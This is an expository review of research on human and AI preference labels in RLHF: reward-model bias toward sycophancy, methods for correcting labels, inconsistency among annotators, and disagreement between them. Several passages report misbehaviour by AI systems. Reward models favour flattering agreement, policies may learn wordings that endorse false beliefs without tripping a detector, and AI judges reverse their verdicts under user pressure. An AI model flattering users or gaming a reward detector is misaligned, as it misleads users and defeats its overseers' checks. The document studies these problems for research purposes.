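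Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They prove that the correction changes the policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. To use it, a developer needs a program that detects both when the user is wrong and when the response agrees with them. Penalising all agreement would train the policy to contradict users who are right. The policy may also learn wordings that endorse a false belief without triggering the detector.

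An easier approach is to add an instruction to the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues placed a user's request for truthful answers at the start of every conversation that the Claude 2 preference model scored. Best-of-N selection then produced less sycophantic responses than it did without the request. They also tested the preference model without the request on the hardest misconceptions, using it to choose the best of 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic. It chose a sycophantic response for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

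### Rubrics that limit what the reward can learn

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't by itself remove shared biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because judges using them tended to favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write grading rules for each. One rule rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, they trained one small Llama model under its rules and another under rules that emphasised the opposite value. The models trained under the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained under the opposite values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

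*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes such incentives visible by splitting the reward into named parts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models score a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The initial weights come from a regression that fits the reward to an AI judge's rankings.

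One criterion measures sycophancy, which a grader can't reliably detect from a single response. The grader therefore compares the response with new ones to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. When Gemma 3 supplied the rankings, the regression gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could read this weight and change it, whereas an ordinary reward model would have hidden the incentive among billions of parameters.

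They then tested whether models rated a text differently depending on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Stronger penalties on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference in ratings for all three models they trained. The difference also shrank for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because sycophancy was graded imprecisely.

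A more general safeguard is to constrain the signs of the weights, so that undesirable behaviours can have only zero or negative weights and desirable ones only zero or positive weights, whatever the labels favour. This gave similar results. But if the labels reward flattery and the sycophancy weight can't go above zero, the regression may instead raise the weight of a related criterion, such as warmth.

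The choice of criteria can also block a bias that none of the criteria measure directly. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations, while those trained with rubric-based rewards changed little. The rubric measured whether a model treated people differently by gender, but not which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype. The protection is incomplete because other criteria can correlate with the stereotype. The experiments also selected training responses from a fixed pool, which gave the policies little opportunity to exploit gaps in the rubric.

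### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

If a developer doesn't know which feature causes the bias, a small set of trusted labels can show the bias's overall effect on training. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed one such method, ABC-Align, for cheap AI-generated labels.

1. Human annotators label a small set of pairs, and an AI judge labels the same pairs and a much larger set.
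2. At each training step, the method computes the update that each group of labels would give.
3. The difference between the human and AI updates on the small set estimates the AI judge's bias.
4. The method adds a share $a$ of that difference to the AI-based update, and separately adjusts how much the large set counts.

With $a = 1$ the correction removes the AI judge's bias on average, but it also brings in the noise of the small human sample. With a smaller $a$, a fraction $1-a$ of the bias remains. If the large set is big enough, the best choice is

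$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the update, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S/n$ is the noise in the correction. When the squared bias equals this noise, the method applies half of the correction. With four times as many human labels, it would apply 80%.

Frankel and colleagues flipped labels at random in their main reward-model test, so we can learn little about bias from it. In another test, they used small reward models as judges. Their errors were concentrated in answers with certain styles, such as verbose or heavily formatted ones. Human labels covered 5% of the data, and the table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models.

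| AI judge | Agreement with human labels | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction ($a=1$) | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels did harm once the judge was poor enough, and ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, it gained five points over human labels alone, even though the judge was untrained and its labels carried no useful information. Some of ABC-Align's advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps a side effect on the training process.

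ABC-Align treats the human labels as the truth, so $B$ measures only how the AI judge differs from the annotators. If both favor flattery equally, the estimated bias is zero and the bias toward flattery stays in the reward. Removing a bias that annotators share requires trusted labels from people who work differently, for example by checking the user's claim against a source before they choose. These people could also find pairs of responses that are equally good except that one agrees with the user. If ordinary annotators chose the agreeing response 59% of the time, a developer would need about 250 of these pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level.

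## When the same person judges the same thing differently

Unlike most shared biases, context-dependent inconsistency shows up when the developer asks the same annotator again, perhaps on another day or in different words.

An annotator comparing two condolence messages, one warm and one practical, might pick the warm one on Monday and the practical one on Thursday, after an hour of checking factual answers. If the annotator has a considered judgement about which message is better, one of the two labels is wrong by that standard. Otherwise, neither label is right or wrong, but the dataset still records a preference.

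A repeat test measures how often this happens. If an annotator picks a given response with probability $p$ on each occasion, independently of the last, two labels on the same pair match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An annotator who is evenly split between two responses will choose the same one twice 50% of the time, and one who picks a particular response on 80% of occasions will repeat their choice 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this variation, so a mismatch doesn't prove the annotator was careless.

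### No opinion, a new opinion or a misread task

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases its categories of annotation responses, described earlier, on older research on surveys and decisions. The idea that people answer without having an opinion goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people and issues, the correlation was close to zero. People who have no opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results change a great deal when "don't know" is one of the options.

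The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference out of whatever seems relevant when someone asks for it. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, though the two are the same fact. The political scientist John Zaller explained such results by saying that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind.

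Finally, an annotator may misread the task or skip the text. If a reply that only repeats the user's message gets a high score, the annotator probably didn't read it.

| Cause | Same question again | Same question, reworded | Obvious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Matches about as often as chance | Matches about as often as chance | Few, since nothing is at stake |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Often matches | Shifts with the wording | Usually right |
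| Misread or skipped text | Varies with attention | Varies with attention | Sometimes wrong |
| Settled preference | Matches | Matches | Right |

Annotators with no opinion add nearly random flips to the training labels, but those who form opinions on the spot can all lean the same way if they see the same wording, which creates a systematic bias.

### Repeated content in PRISM

To look for changed answers, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person had rated very similar things. For the first, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each response with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see.

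Ghafouri and colleagues converted the prompts into embeddings and looked for pairs of prompts from the same annotator with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They found 683 such pairs. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 136 pairs (19.9%).

That percentage doesn't measure how often annotators changed their minds, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same response as well as a matching prompt. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring two different answers. To calculate how often people scored the same content differently, we would need to know how many of the 683 pairs had identical responses.

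The claim that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs is weaker still. Only about 27% of annotators in the smaller set had any conflicting pair, so the median there would be zero. The claim fits a much larger set from the robustness checks, which has 43,933 pairs and a conflict rate of 54.9%. Participants saw up to four answers to each opening prompt. Pairing the answers within each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations would give up to 48,066 pairs, so the larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt, which should get different scores.

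The best evidence is 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
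| Misread task | 4 (9%) | A reply that repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with the user about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

These are shares of the inconsistent cases, because the researchers kept only pairs whose scores were at least 15 points apart. We can't infer from them what share of all labels comes from people without an opinion. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content when they sorted the cases. For that reason, they put all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk under "no opinion", so the link between small talk and having no opinion is largely a result of how they sorted the cases.

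Some of these people may have given both ratings at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM's interface had participants rate two responses from the same model, and short replies can easily come out identical. Several of the examples are thank-yous or follow-up remarks that hardly anyone would type word for word in two separate conversations. Giving 100 and 50 to identical replies in the same turn is strange, but it doesn't show that a person's judgment changed over time. Perhaps the participants assumed the replies must differ.

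### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The other dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of those cases (35.7%).

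Many of those differences were probably justified. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two per seed, so two similar prompts can be versions that were meant to differ in harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues read the seven pairs and decided that four should get different scores. In one of those four, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked about pupils' personal details more broadly.

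The 15-point cut-off is also a problem. It was chosen because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in score. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, about a third of them will exceed it even if all the shifts are small.

The stricter count is more useful. It includes only differences of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between prompts that should differ. This leaves 78 of the 673 cases, or 11.6%. The three equivalent pairs give the clearest evidence about the effect of wording.

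| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One annotator gave 100 to a reactor prompt about overriding boron controls and ignoring alarms, and 0 to one about adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The average gap of 15 points between the reactor prompts matters more for training than one person's gap. About as many people gave the app prompts very different scores, but those differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. On the reactor prompts, the differences mostly went in the same direction, so a model trained on the average scores would learn that one wording is safer.

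The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. The milder one is a question about how to maximise power output, which may sound like a power station's normal business to someone who doesn't know what the shutdown system is for. One researcher made these judgements, and nobody repeated them independently. A follow-up survey found a wording effect for about 13% of participants, but that was only two people out of 15.

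### The harm verdicts that changed after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict on a prompt. For this they used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same annotator's scores}}$$

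A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive.

But this ratio compares scores for different prompts, and PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts. An annotator who gives 100 to everything about self-harm and low scores to everything about office work gets a lower ratio than a more careful annotator who scores a worried parent's question about self-harm differently from a request for instructions. Anyone who always rates near the top would also pass the 15-point test, because their scores can't differ by much. Dividing by the annotator's own variance corrects for this only if the high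 scores are spread evenly over the themes.

The best-known result is that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% figure comes from.

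Some verdicts were bound to change, because the more consistent half scored 13 points higher and Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, many of which would be close to the dividing line. Using a random half of the annotators would also have changed some verdicts, but there is no figure for how many. We also don't know whether the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

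### A repeat test on choices

These results all concern scores, but a preference label records a choice. An annotator in a bad mood might score two responses 67 and 34 instead of 87 and 54. Both scores drop by 20 points, but the preferred response stays the same. If two responses score 71 and 70, though, a three-point change in just one score can reverse their order. Kirk and colleagues expected their slider to add some inconsistency to each person's ratings, because scoring takes more thought than choosing.

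*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%.

| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
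|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |

By the formula above, we would expect 68% from people who pick the same response four times out of five. The people in this sample may have been more consistent than that, because the scale included "about the same", and changing an answer to a tie would have counted as a mismatch. The sample is also small. Even if we treat the 75 pairs as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, though the Bradley-Terry model predicts a gap in that direction.

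This experiment suggests that people judging answers to their own questions might choose differently about a third of the time when asked again three days later. Paid annotators judging answers to strangers' prompts could be more or less consistent.

### People who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu borrowed a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed one response and told them they had selected it. On four of those pages, the response was the one they had rejected.

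Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. In the original 2005 experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

The experiment tests whether people remember the text they chose and are willing to contradict what the screen shows. It doesn't show that their choices meant nothing, because someone can choose a response for good reasons and then forget its exact wording, especially when the two responses are similar.

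The explanations suggest that many people still had their original choice partly in mind. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases, the reasons fitted the swapped response. One participant, for example, had chosen a better answer about Lucifer but praised the muddled one that replaced it as "specific and accurate". The remaining 71 undetected cases contained only vague praise. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire.

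Most importantly, participants didn't have to choose again, and Wu lists a repeat test as future work. The interface recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap couldn't make that label wrong. In earlier choice-blindness studies, a swap did influence people's later choices, which shows that a preference can be changed but not that it was unstable before the swap. The label-corruption experiment in Wu's paper shows what wrong labels do to a reward model, not how common unstable choices are.

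Some developers might ask annotators to justify their choices in writing as a quality check. If people can write a sensible justification for a response they rejected, as the swaps suggest, that check is weaker than it looks.

AI judges have a related problem. Wu tested fifteen older language models, and nine almost always objected when told calmly that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. But when a user said the rejected response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

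### Display order and question format

In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

A small habit of this kind can reverse a close choice. Suppose response A's true score is 0.4 higher than B's, and an annotator's habit adds 0.8 to whichever response is on the left. The annotator picks A 77% of the time when it is on the left and 40% of the time when it is on the right. If the interface shuffles the sides, the average is 58%, close to the 60% expected without the habit.

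Display order doesn't always matter this much. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again in reversed order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, so at least two thirds of the ratings stayed the same. But annotators rating similarity don't choose between the responses, so a habit of favouring one side has less opportunity to affect their ratings.

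The question format can also matter. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, direct comparisons of the same responses. They checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. Across 500 human comparisons, the two formats disagreed about 59% of the time.

Most of that disagreement involved ties. In 45% of cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen when two decent responses both get a 6. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of cases, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner. However, the labels combined answers from several people, so some of these reversals are disagreements between annotators rather than one person changing their mind.

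The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over the unassisted language model, according to human judges.

| How the judges gave their verdict | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
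|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

A developer who used only direct comparisons would conclude that comparison data is far better for training, while one who used only ratings would see almost no difference.

### Collecting steadier labels

The most direct check is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items, so that people don't just remember their answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is only enough to spot someone who answers almost at random. An annotator who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from about 58% to 92%. With 100 repeats and the same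 match rate, the range is about 71% to 87%.

The researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so identifying inconsistent annotators would require testing them directly. But asking the same question again can't reveal an annotator who misunderstands a criterion in the same way every time.

Shuffling the sides stops a position habit from favouring one model, but the habit still adds noise. Showing some pairs in both orders measures the habit. Bansal and colleagues did this for every pair that GPT-3.5 compared and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order.

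A tie option lets people avoid inventing a preference. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged the same 209 pairs and could answer that the responses were equally good. Their answers differed on 30% of the pairs, but they chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. This compares two groups, not one person's answers over time, but it shows how many contradictory labels a tie option can prevent. It also leaves less training data, because the usual reward-model loss doesn't use ties and developers often drop them. "About the same" and "I can't judge" should be separate options, because an annotator who can't follow two proofs hasn't judged them equally good.

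Clearer criteria help when people waver between different ideas of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking about accuracy and completeness separately instead of asking which response is better overall. To test whether a question's wording matters, a developer can ask half of the annotators "Is this response helpful?" and the other half "Does this response assist the user effectively?" If the answers differ on average, the wording is affecting the labels. However, detailed criteria change what the labels measure. Annotators may apply a strict rubric very consistently but reveal little about which answer they would want.

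### What a loss function can't recover

A better training method can't replace these checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the usual theory, which treats each label as one random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Suppose 70% of labels on some kind of pair favour response A. This could be because 70% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or because everyone is torn and picks A 70% of the time. With one label per pair, both populations produce the same data, so every loss function gives the same result for both. A repeat test would distinguish them, because people's two answers would match 100% of the time in the first population and 58% of the time in the second.

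Repeated judgments can also help set the flip rate that robust DPO needs, but only if we assume that annotators have settled preferences and slip at random. Under that assumption, a match rate of 68% implies a flip rate of 20%. But an annotator whose own preference is split 80–20 would produce the same match rate without making any errors, and the correction would then exaggerate that preference.

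Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a more elaborate model could include separate terms for annotators and items. Such a model still needs data in which the relevant condition varies. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a comforting answer over a frank one when asked which is more supportive, and 45% do when asked which is more useful. If the developer asked only which was more supportive, no one could work out the 45% from the dataset. The developer could detect a gap that large by varying the wording for a few hundred pairs and recording which version each annotator saw.

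## Disagreement between people that is not an error

Even perfectly consistent annotators would give conflicting labels, because people want different things. When someone asks how to descale a kettle, one annotator may want three lines of instructions, while another may want a longer answer that explains why vinegar works and whether it harms the seals. If each picks the answer they prefer, their labels will conflict even though neither annotator has made an error.

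A developer who "corrects" the second label to match the first introduces an error, because the dataset then falsely records that both people want three lines.

### How often annotators split, and over what

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair, or publish only the combined label of several annotators. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each response in about 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the scores in a pair as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

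Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

These percentages alone don't show that people wanted different things. If four annotators all wanted the same response but each picked the wrong one 10% of the time, they would still split on 34% of pairs, and three such annotators would split on 27%.

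Reading the pairs gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
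| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Physical discipline for pets |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | A sum in garbled spelling |
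| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | A video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two replies to a loaded question about Latinos |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% | Two wrong algorithms for a problem in number theory |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or different readings of the request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The main exception is the last row, which covers mistakes that annotators may have missed or weighed differently. When an annotator misses a mistake and prefers the response that contains it, the label is factually wrong.

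The other rows are less certain than they look. The researchers worked with existing annotations, so they had to infer each annotator's reasons from the text. In nearly every pair, one response is longer than the other, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to length when it had another cause. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

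Experts can disagree in this way too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes the disagreement it found among experts to their different frameworks and norms.

### The same people, asked in two ways

If a split comes from lasting differences in taste, it should reappear when the same people judge the same responses in another format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) came close to testing this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. Their annotators were 33 computer science students, two for each of 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. Both students rated each response in the pair from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two.

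The two students agreed at similar rates in both formats, on 54% of pairs when the researchers derived preferences from the ratings and on 59% when the students chose directly. But the pairs they disagreed on differed between formats. The size of their disagreement on a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. The pairs with the strongest disagreement had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean the same pairs in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous however one asks, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task.

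This is evidence against fixed tastes being the cause of most disagreements, but the comparison exaggerates the change. The researchers measured disagreement in ratings by the gap between two students' scores for the same response. If a strict student scores two responses 2 and 1 and a generous student scores them 5 and 4, they disagree strongly by this measure, even though both prefer the first response. The experiment also had no group that did the same task twice, so some of the change may come from students who would have answered differently the second time even if the task had stayed the same.

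### When 60% want a short answer

Suppose 60% of an assistant's users always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one. Each user labels one pair, and nobody makes a mistake. The short answer gets 60% of the labels, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher.

That single score describes a person who mildly prefers short answers, but the real users all have firm preferences. If the starting model gives short and long answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 raises the share of short answers to 98%, so almost nobody among the 40% of users who prefer long answers gets one.

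Suppose instead that every user wants a short answer, but 40% of the labels are flipped at random. The short answer again gets 60% of the labels, the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41, and the policy again gives short answers 98% of the time, which now suits every user.

The usual remedies for noise help with the second population but harm the first, where they exaggerate a majority whose size was already correct in the original labels. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 40% would raise the learned preference for short answers from 60% to 100%. Majority voting with five labels per pair would raise the share of labels for the short answer to 68%.

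A third possibility is that 20% of users want a short answer, and the other 80% don't care but have to choose, so they guess. Short answers would then also get 60% of the choices. The table shows what a developer would see in each case.

| Population | Labels for the short answer | Two people give the same label | One person gives the same label twice | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
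| 60% want short, 40% want long | 60% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| All want short, 40% of labels flipped | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| 20% want short, 80% don't care | 60% | 52% | 60% | 80% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two responses can't separate stable disagreement between people from random labeling errors, however many labels a developer collects. Asking the same people to label the pair twice can separate them, and ten people would usually be enough. If 40% of the labels were random flips, all ten people would match their own earlier label only about once in 700 tries.

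Instead of repeating the same pair, a developer who records who gave each label could look at a person's labels on 20 similar pairs. In the first population, each person would choose the short answer either 20 times or never, while in the second, nearly everyone would choose it about 12 times. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 examples each on average, so a real dataset could support this kind of check.

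Annotators have different tastes and also change their minds. Saravanan and colleagues show how to separate the two by subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. The remainder is due to lasting differences. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people disagreed with themselves 25% of the time and with each other 48% of the time, lasting differences would account for 23 of the 48 percentage points, or about half.

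A lasting difference can still be an error, such as a consistent misreading of the instructions, so a developer can't tell from the calculation whether to respect the difference.

A small simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) is a partial exception to the need for annotator identities. A model recovered two annotators' separate preferences from anonymous labels. But the researchers had given the model the number of annotators and the correct rule for how each one chose, neither of which a developer with real labels knows.

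### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. Annotators' tastes are one example. The day of the week or the question the annotator was answering could be others.

They prove that ordinary training deals with hidden context by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election under this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below. For responses, the equivalent is the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

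$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ across all hidden contexts. With unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks responses in this order. This is because, at the best fit, each response's total predicted wins equal its total recorded wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more recorded wins must have a higher score.

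The Borda count depends on how often a response wins, not directly on how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses one unit of convenience when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each low-income student gains ten units. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of the labels go against it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

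No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a mild preference and a strong one can produce the same label. But giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda count ranks responses by their average benefit if the hidden context acts like well-behaved random noise that is the same for every response.

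*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO follows the Borda count too. In one of its examples, three equally common types of users value summaries as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, but DPO ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others. Even with this small margin, if the starting model writes all three lengths equally often and β is 0.1, DPO produces medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with 2% for a policy trained on the average values.

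The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer happened to include, and collecting more labels wouldn't fix this. In another of the paper's examples, two responses are nearly tied, and increasing a third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses their order.

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average value across types of users. Anonymous labels aren't enough to determine that average, but they derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only two labels from each person. If every type of user labels each pair, they can find the best policy exactly, but their method then learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs.

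### Reward models that choose a side

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B to see how they score pairs on which annotators disagree. Two were trained on MultiPref, one on majority verdicts and the other on every annotator's label. The table shows how strongly each of these two favoured the response it scored higher, as an average predicted probability.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority verdicts | Trained on all labels |
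|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses | 82% | 69% |

Training on all the labels made the model less confident on both divided and agreed pairs. On HelpSteer2, models trained this way were slightly less decisive on divided pairs than the majority-trained model (72% compared with 75%). A policy trained on these scores therefore gets nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for writing something that everyone prefers.

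AI judges, which many benchmarks use to compare models, have the same problem. An AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. Of the 50 prompts that Zhang and colleagues' method ranked as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time, so a model whose developer had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would lose points for refusing.

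### Scores with a spread

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response. In the simplest version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each response an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ means that the value of the response depends heavily on something the model can't see.

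They tested this on HH-RLHF, where annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The reward model's training data didn't include which question the annotator had answered. When the model was trained on the helpfulness half alone, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in its scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness half and fell to 53% for the combined data, a drop that revealed the effect of the hidden question.

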